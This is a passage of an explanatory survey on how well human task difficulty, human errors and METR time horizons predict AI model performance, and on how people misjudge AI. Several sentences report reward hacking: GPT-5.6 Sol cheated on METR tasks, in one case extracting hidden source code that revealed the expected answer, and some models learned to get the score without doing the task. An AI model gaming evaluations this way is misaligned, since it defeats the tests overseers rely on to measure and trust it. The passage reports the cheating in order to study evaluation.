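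Inefficient learning should matter most when a task is rare, when nobody has recorded how to do it, or when it changes faster than developers can retrain a model. Driving and robotics are common examples, because companies have to collect much of the data themselves. An office job may present the same problem if it depends on the habits of a few colleagues or on a product that came out last week. Patel therefore expects common tasks to be much easier to automate than unusual ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also predicts that people will keep an advantage in work that requires adapting faster than a model can be trained.

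That forecast is more useful than one based on the total number of tokens, because evidence could prove it wrong. Researchers could choose tasks that take people equally long to learn but differ in how much has been written about them, and compare how well new models do on them. They could also record how many expert examples developers need for each additional skill. If that number fell from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen, models would have become much more like human learners in the way that matters to employers, even if pretraining still took 40 trillion tokens.

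## Experiments on whether human difficulty and human errors predict those of models

The size of a model's training set does not show which future tasks the model will get wrong. A natural guess is that it will struggle with the tasks people find difficult. If so, a careful user could check its answers to hard arithmetic problems and trust its answers to easy ones. Researchers have tested this guess by ranking tasks by human difficulty and checking whether models succeed less often on the harder ones. They have also tested whether models make mistakes that psychologists have documented in people.

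### Easy and hard questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM family. They used five kinds of question: adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the biggest city within a certain distance of another, answering science questions, and reorganizing information such as a conference schedule. For most of these they found a measurable feature that matched how hard people expected a question to be, such as how often a sum requires carrying a digit. They then scored every question from 0 to 100, estimating the percentage of people who would fail it. The sum 24,427 + 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores 50, and naming the biggest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

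Models got fewer questions right as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were all high except for the BLOOM models on addition. But human difficulty was a poor guide to which questions a model would reliably get right. Models that could solve very hard questions still failed some of the easiest, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest level of difficulty. Only GPT-4 came close to a perfect score, on the easier science questions.

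Zhou and colleagues use "difficulty concordance" to mean the match between how hard questions are for humans and how often models get them wrong. It was lower in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and hard questions. Such improvement can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 90% and 80%. If there are equally many easy and hard questions, a user who checks only the hard ones misses a seventh of the old model's errors but a third of the new one's.

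People also tend to hedge or give up when a question is too hard for them, but the models did not follow this pattern. The earliest models often failed to give any usable answer. Later ones nearly always answered, whether or not they were right, and the share of questions they declined seldom rose with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused some of this by adding more difficult material to the training data and penalizing answers that sounded uncertain.

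All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers left out systems that use external tools or reason at length. A current model that adds two numbers by running a short program will get 3,913 + 92 right, which was one of their examples of a baffling failure. In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people and reasoning models on seven kinds of reasoning problem. They timed the people and counted the tokens each model wrote before answering. Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens, both within each kind of problem and between kinds. Human difficulty therefore predicts how many tokens a reasoning model will use, but this doesn't show that it predicts the model's errors, since a model that writes more on a hard problem may still get it right.

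Mitchell explains the term "jagged intelligence" in her Yale Review article of that name. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but an AI model may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one. She describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, yet models did much worse on such problems than on the originals.

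Current chatbots get Oliver's kiwis right. Mitchell's general claim also needs a qualification, because skills do go together when researchers compare models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed dozens of models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that a single common factor accounted for most of the variation. A model that is better at maths than others is usually better at coding and general knowledge too, so a forecaster can use its rank on one benchmark to guess its rank on another. The jaggedness appears in which particular questions the model misses.

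### Rating questions by what they demand

A single measure of difficulty works badly partly because people can fail two questions at the same rate for different reasons. Half of all adults might fail to name the capital of Burkina Faso, and half might fail to multiply 17 by 24 in their heads. A language model would easily answer the first question, but until recently it might have failed the second.

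Zhou and a larger group of colleagues therefore replaced the single scale with 18 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They called the system ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Each scale measures one thing that a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of what other people think. A score of 0 means the question makes no real demand of that kind, and scores above 5 are possible. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with nearly 290,000 ratings in total. A language model rated the questions by following written rubrics.

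To use ADeLe, researchers give a model the rated questions and record which ones it gets right. They can then plot its success against each scale to find its ability on that scale, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They also train a much simpler program, called the assessor, on the ratings and results. The assessor uses a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly.

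Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The assessor's advantage over programs that made predictions directly from a question's wording was largest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, where forecasters most need help.

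ADeLe is only partly a human-learning comparison. Its scales come from human psychology, and a person can understand them. But the researchers measure how much each demand matters to each model instead of assuming it matters as much as it would to a person. Two especially relevant scales are "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need for the task, and "atypicality", which reflects how unlikely it is that something similar appears in books or on the internet. Long tasks are hard for both people and models, but atypical tasks may be hard mainly for models.

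An assessor needs results from the model whose success it predicts, so ADeLe alone cannot forecast how well a model that hasn't been built will perform. That forecast requires a measure that has changed steadily from one model to the next.

### METR's time horizon

The most influential measure of this kind uses the time people take to complete tasks. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

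1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

2. A model attempts each task six times. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

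3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.

4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the point where it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve has a simple form. If *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls, then

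odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*

In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. This corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86, because an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and 5^0.86 is about 4. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little under half.

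The measure describes how long the task takes a person, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish much sooner.

The time humans took on METR's tasks was a good predictor of how often models succeeded at them. When Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon method in March 2025, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in models' average success. They also found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with more tasks and new software. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days using the earlier tasks and software.

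The figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the last, which comes from an evaluation by METR (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
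| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), if cheating counts as failure |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is a doubling every 4.7 months.

The intervals for the last two models are wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard for them. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A curve cannot show where a model starts to fail if the model hardly ever fails, and METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

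GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when METR excluded those runs. METR did not consider either estimate robust.

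Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, many of them its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how much errors in the human times could change the results. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's people were systematically faster or slower than typical by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Witkin's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler had no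 data to check.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little improvement to do most half-hour tasks, but much more to get from half-hour tasks to five-hour ones.

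The horizon took 21 months to grow tenfold from GPT-4 to o1, even though most of that gap lies in the range where progress should have been easy. It then grew from 40 minutes with o1 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in only 14 months. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were five hours, the bottom of its interval, growth would have been faster over this harder range. Fithian's correction thus strengthens the case that progress sped up after 2024.

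### How far human time carries over

METR chose tasks that a program could score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

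*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR published in November 2026. The set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

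OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63, so longer tasks were harder, as METR's method implies.

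The type of work mattered far more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring as for writing this code. If length had the same effect throughout, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to lower the odds that much. Monitoring tasks may be shorter than the others, which would explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to be 40 times shorter.

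These figures put the agents' 50% horizon at between two and three hours, well below the 11 hours METR estimated for a model released four months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the exaggeration is growing. Some of the difference may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know theirs. A job that takes an insider three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. The lower figure is still more useful for planning work at a company like OpenAI.

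### Why human time can rank tasks for a machine

It is a little surprising that the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success at all, because a model doesn't get tired, writes code faster than any programmer and may have been trained on the manual for every tool it uses.

One explanation is that longer tasks have more places to go wrong. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute that a task would take a person. Its success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

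chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

This explanation requires only that a task with twice as much human work contains about twice as many steps at which the model could fail, so it can hold even if the model doesn't think like a person. METR's definition of a task helps, because it excludes jobs that workers could split up and do separately. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

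By Ord's formula, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes and only 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's original results imply that the model would reach 80% at 24 minutes and succeed at 23% of eight-hour tasks. Success therefore falls off more gradually than it would if every task of a given length were equally hard.

Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ in difficulty for a model. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore predicted the average success rate in that range, but the result on most of the tasks depended on something else.

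The strong overall correlation is also due in large part to the wide range of task lengths, from a few seconds to many hours. Almost any measure of a task's size would distinguish a two-second job from an eight-hour one. Fithian's results suggest that human time is hardly any use within the much narrower range a manager might have to choose from, such as ten minutes to half an hour.

### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

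Difficulty is a coarse measure, and psychologists also know a lot about how particular errors arise. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu, Tom Griffiths and colleagues used some of this knowledge to make predictions about models. Models usually do better at maths and logic if they write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. To find tasks where it would make models do worse, Liu's group chose six on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words.

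Written reasoning made models much worse at three of the six tasks. One used strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules. After seeing some examples, people are better at recognizing new strings that fit if they go by feel than if they try to work out the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points lower on this task than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. Another task was to recognize a face, which people find harder after describing it in words. The models with image input also did worse at this when they reasoned in writing. In the third, models had to learn labels for a list of vehicles, and the labels mostly followed a pattern but had exceptions. GPT-4o needed more than four times as many passes through the list when it reasoned in writing, apparently because it kept returning to the general pattern.

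Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. People who have to pick the best of several apartments from a long list of features can do worse if they deliberate, because they can't keep all the features in mind. A model has the whole list in its prompt, and reasoning tended to help. People are better at judging how far they can tilt a glass before it spills if they imagine the movement than if they reason about it, but a language model has no sense of movement. In the last task, people who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction, but models did not show this effect consistently.

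Liu's group concluded that a human result should carry over to a model when the cause of the human error also applies to the model. This criterion is close to Bartha's test for analogies and fits the results well. Words describe faces poorly no matter who uses them, whereas trouble remembering apartment features is a human limitation. But the researchers came up with some of these explanations after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to choose a dozen more tasks, write down for each whether the cause applies to models, and only then run the experiment.

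Three correct predictions out of six is still better than it sounds, because written reasoning seldom makes a model so much worse. Six tasks picked at random would probably have included no drop of 36 points. But the results are for models from 2024. Many newer models adjust how long they reason to suit the task, so the harm may be smaller now.

### Logic and belief

People are also bad at judging an argument separately from its conclusion. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," although it has the same invalid form as "All flowers need water; dogs need water; therefore dogs are flowers." Psychologists call this a content effect.

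Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models too. In work first released in 2022 and published in final form in 2024, they compared several models with people on three kinds of logic problem. Like people, the models were more accurate when real-world facts supported the logically correct answer. The models were also less confident on problems that people took longer to answer.

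The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task. A player sees four cards marked D, K, 3 and 7, and chooses which to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as who is old enough to drink beer. Large models also did better with realistic rules. But they beat people by a wide margin overall, and their mistakes were different from people's.

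In 2023, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues compared people with Google's PaLM 2 models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises like the one about roses, and found a similar mixture. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people. But the order in which a problem mentioned things affected even the largest model's answers, as it does people's, and the model confidently drew some of the same false conclusions.

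A forecaster in 2022 would have been right to expect models to make human-like errors, instead of assuming they would be perfectly logical because they run on computers. But the errors were not permanent. Later models have written long machine-checked proofs, in which every step must be valid and not just believable, so they can reason without relying on plausibility when they have time and a program checks their work.

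It is also unclear whether the comparison with people explains the result. "Roses are flowers" is a far more common kind of statement than "dogs are flowers", so a system that has learned to predict text should favour it regardless of how people reason. To test which explanation is better, we need cases where their predictions differ.

### Predicting errors from training

Tom McCoy and colleagues, including Griffiths, looked for such cases in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They argued that to understand a language model, we should ask what problem it was trained to solve, which for models of the time was predicting the next word of internet text. From this they predicted that a model would do better at tasks that are common in such text, at questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a smaller extent, at questions with likely wording. They expected these effects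 even in tasks where the right answer does not depend on probability.

They tested this on 11 tasks, including decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when it was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A person decoding letter by letter does the same amount of work in both cases, although an ordinary sentence may help her notice a mistake.

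GPT-4 was also better at shifting letters by 13 places than by other amounts. People on the internet use a shift of 13 to hide jokes and spoilers, so examples are plentiful. A person working by hand would find a shift of 2 much easier. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. People would find these two calculations about equally hard.

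In another such example from Mitchell's article, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and far worse on later ones. The later problems were presumably not much harder for human programmers. If we know a model's training data, we can predict when a drop like this will occur to within a few months.

At first, reasoning models reduced these effects but didn't remove them. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which was much better overall and made especially large gains on rare versions of common tasks. But its success rate on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Newer models that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a program to shift the letters, which works equally well for every message and every shift.

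Developers have also changed what they train models to do, so forecasts based on training have to change too. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can score the results. A forecaster who knew only this could have predicted fast progress in coding and mathematics and slower progress at choosing research directions or judging arguments, which is what METR's November tests found. She might also have predicted that some models would learn to get the score without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. She could not have predicted that from how long METR's contractors took on a task.

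### Comparing the two kinds of prediction

In a 2024 experiment, Akshara Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode ciphers with every possible shift, this time writing out its reasoning. A person can undo a shift by counting forwards or backwards through the 26 letters, so a shift of 13 takes the most work because it is equally far in both directions. If only human effort mattered, GPT-4's success rate should fall steadily towards 13 and then rise again. The success rate should instead stand out at 13, and elsewhere depend on how often each shift appears online, if only familiarity mattered.

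Both predictions were partly right. Success generally fell as the number of letters to count increased, as predicted from the amount of human work. The large exception was a peak at 13, where the human comparison predicts the worst result. The training data did predict this peak. Changing the probability of the hidden message moved GPT-4's success rate from 26% to 70%.

In much of the other evidence too, human difficulty predicts model difficulty best within one kind of task, where harder questions mostly require more of the same work, such as carrying more digits, unscrambling more letters or writing more code. It predicts poorly across kinds of task, as with OpenAI's agents, because models have had much more practice at some kinds of work than others. Knowing about their training helps most in those comparisons. In 2025, for example, the Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh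 and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needs 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. They suggested that river puzzles of that size are rare on the web. Human difficulty may also have contributed, since the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple recipe and the river puzzle does not.

Predicting a model's abilities from its training is difficult in practice because leading developers do not publish their training data. An outsider can guess that Celsius conversions are common, but cannot look up how often a model practised writing code for a particular kind of server. Forecasters can estimate how long almost any job takes a human, and even a rough estimate allows some prediction. Training also explained why models improved slowly at judgement, but it would have been less useful for predicting when they would improve,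 whereas METR's human times gave forecasters a trend to extend.

Other models' errors may predict a particular model's errors better than human difficulty or human errors do. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models were especially likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. To predict where next year's model will fail, a forecaster could therefore start with what this year's models get wrong, and use human difficulty for tasks that no model has yet tried.

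## Experiments on how people predict AI performance

How hard a task is for humans only loosely predicts whether a model will fail at it, so people who judge models by human difficulty will sometimes be wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses the term "human projection" for people's tendency to assume that whatever predicts human performance also predicts AI performance. Researchers have measured how strong this tendency is and how it affects people's decisions to use AI.

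### A model of human projection

The model starts with how people judge one another. It assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a subject such as maths, and that each problem has a level of difficulty. The chance of solving a problem rises with the person's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Designers of standardized tests make similar assumptions when they estimate pupils' ability.

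Failing an easy problem is a much clearer sign of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem is a clearer sign of high ability than solving an easy one. For example, suppose strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 15%. Weak pupils then fail easy problems ten times as often as strong pupils, but hard problems only about twice as often.

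Projection occurs when someone applies this reasoning to a machine. The person knows roughly how hard a problem is for people but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for the AI, so their estimate is a mixture:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for the AI

*λ* measures the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If a problem has a difficulty of 10 for people and 50 for the AI, a person with a *λ* of 0.75 will estimate its difficulty for the AI as 20. That person will be too confident that the AI can solve the problem, and will lose too much faith in it if it fails.

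### Predicting answers to school maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested these ideas with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for schools. They gave the problems to adults online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems regardless of how hard people found them, so it did worse than people on the easiest problems and far better on the hardest.

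The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate hardly changed. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the human failure rate, predicted success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.7 points for a person.

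Human difficulty therefore affected predictions for the AI about half as strongly as predictions for humans. This could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI. Alternatively, they may think machines are better at maths in general but still assume that the same problems are hard for machines. Consistent with this, the most optimistic tenth of those predicting human results gave answers that fell by 3.5 points, nearly the same as the figure for ChatGPT.

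Participants also revised a prediction after seeing ChatGPT's answer to a different problem. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

These beliefs were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 on this test, but they were reasonable. Participants had no record of which problems it failed, and Zhou and colleagues found that most models got fewer questions right as questions got harder for humans. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a system should probably expect it to tend to do worse on questions that humans find harder. People make a mistake if they keep relying on that expectation after seeing evidence against it.

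### Choosing when to use an AI

In theory, projection leads people to use AI for everything or for nothing. A manager who sees an AI beat her staff at hard problems concludes that it is more able than they are and will also beat them at easy ones. If she first sees it fail at easy problems, she may never try it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux show that as AI improves, such a manager starts using it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

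One experiment used two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each. Then they decided who would solve ten more problems from each set.

For one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. The other group read about a "black box", with no reference to anything human. In the Morgan group, 34% gave both sets to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Giving both sets to the AI was a fairly small mistake here, since the AI would solve about 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

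Only 117 people took part in this version. An earlier version with 309 people also found less over-adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of those participants had not realized which set was harder for people, so for the later version the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but it still reduced over-adoption after the researchers controlled for this. The experiments are good evidence that removing human cues makes people less likely to hand everything to an AI, but weaker evidence that it makes them better judges of what the AI can do.

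### Mistakes a person would not make

People also react to how humanlike an AI's mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey responds to each question by choosing from a set of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are good answers to other questions.

The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which Dewey misunderstood the same question in different ways. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but rated one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install a seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food.

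In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. They could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, but these are only about 15 and 6 people.

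Dewey was usually helpful, so parents who gave up on it because of a strange answer may have lost a useful tool. But the experiment does not show whether strange mistakes are more common in worse chatbots. If they are, the parents had some reason to give up on Dewey.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, went beyond school maths and parenting, collecting 18,972 predictions across 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got another question right, and could then change their estimate. The researchers call the pattern in these changes the human generalization function.

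For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They seemed to think, for instance, that a correct answer about a television comedy was no guide to performance in arithmetic. They tended to change their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Their reactions were consistent enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict fairly well which pairs would lead people to change an estimate.

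Vafa and colleagues point out that this way of generalizing can make a more capable model worse to use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. A user might trust the first only with arithmetic and the second with all mathematics. This user will get more wrong answers from the second model, even though it can answer more questions.

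To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them using a score that rewards confidence in a model's right answers and doubt about its wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might in medicine, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

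This is weak evidence that stronger models do worse in practice. The gap is tiny, and the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe, rather than having people choose questions for these models. They also divided each model's score by the highest it could have reached. In the high-stakes case, the result therefore depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and GPT-4 gets almost no credit for having fewer wrong answers.

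In a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions, people predicted the performance of other people more reliably than that of language models. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan attributed this to models not having the patterns of expertise that people have. He thought people might get better at predicting models as they used them more.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which feedback only partly corrected people's estimates. In it, 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how well an AI or another person had done on them. Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who learned the true score after each set still rated the more accurate AI systems, after 16 sets,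 about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

Human projection doesn't explain that result. Participants expected the AI to perform better than people and to vary less from one subject to another. They seem to have separately believed that machines are good at all kinds of factual questions, and that belief can mislead a forecaster as much as a comparison with people can.

### Predicting what an AI will choose

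Some decisions have no correct answer, such as how much money to risk on a bet. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what an AI will do when faced with such decisions. In January 2025, the 300 participants made choices in nine problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted the average choice the AI chatbot GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming close.

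In one problem, participants could give a stranger any part of 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. To measure such errors, the researchers used this formula:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| ÷ (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

*P* is the average prediction, *Y* is the AI's average choice and *X* is the average human choice. The score is 1 if the prediction matches the AI's choice and 0 if it matches the human one. Here the prediction was 17.3 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.4 from the human one, which gives 0.20, the highest score in the nine problems. The lowest was 0.08.

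The measure uses only distances, so a guess in the wrong direction can go unnoticed. In a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, people risked 32 of their 100 tokens and GPT-4o risked 12. Participants predicted that GPT-4o would risk 36, more than people did, yet the score was still 0.15.

People also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also expected more generosity from GPT-4o in a similar problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Participants who used AI more often did not make better predictions.

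In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted the choices of other people. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as the participants who had predicted GPT-4o's choices, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give 24 of the 100 tokens, and the true figure was 20. Guessing from human behaviour therefore worked well for predicting people but badly for predicting GPT-4o. He and colleagues also show mathematically that someone who projects in this way can end up worse off when an AI becomes more like people, because they may then leave too many decisions to it.

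### Ordinary users and expert forecasters

Nearly all the participants in these studies were ordinary people recruited online, and the models are now old. Current models would probably solve almost all of the 414 maths problems, so people who still assumed that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI would mostly underestimate them on the hard ones. The size of the errors in these studies therefore can't be applied to today's systems, although people may well still judge AI by what humans find difficult.

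The participants were also predicting the performance of systems that already existed. Someone forecasting the AI of 2030 cannot try a few questions on it first, and may therefore be more tempted to compare it with people. But an expert can look up how earlier models improved, which the participants could not do.

The best source on expert forecasts is a panel of AI experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the forecasters' explanations to find out why some predicted fast progress and others slow progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had improved faster on benchmarks than most of the panel had expected.

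Most of the panel's benchmark forecasts were therefore too cautious, but nobody seems to have shown whether comparisons with people caused this. No published study appears to measure how often experts make such comparisons, or whether those who do are more accurate. Researchers could start by sorting the panel's explanations by whether they compare AI with people, then check which group was more accurate on questions that now have answers. Some other suitable questions should have answers soon, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon.

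### Structured analogies

Comparisons can improve forecasts if people use them carefully. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a five-step method for predicting how conflicts such as strikes and hostile takeovers would end.

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the conflict and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
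3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the possible outcomes is closest to what happened in it.
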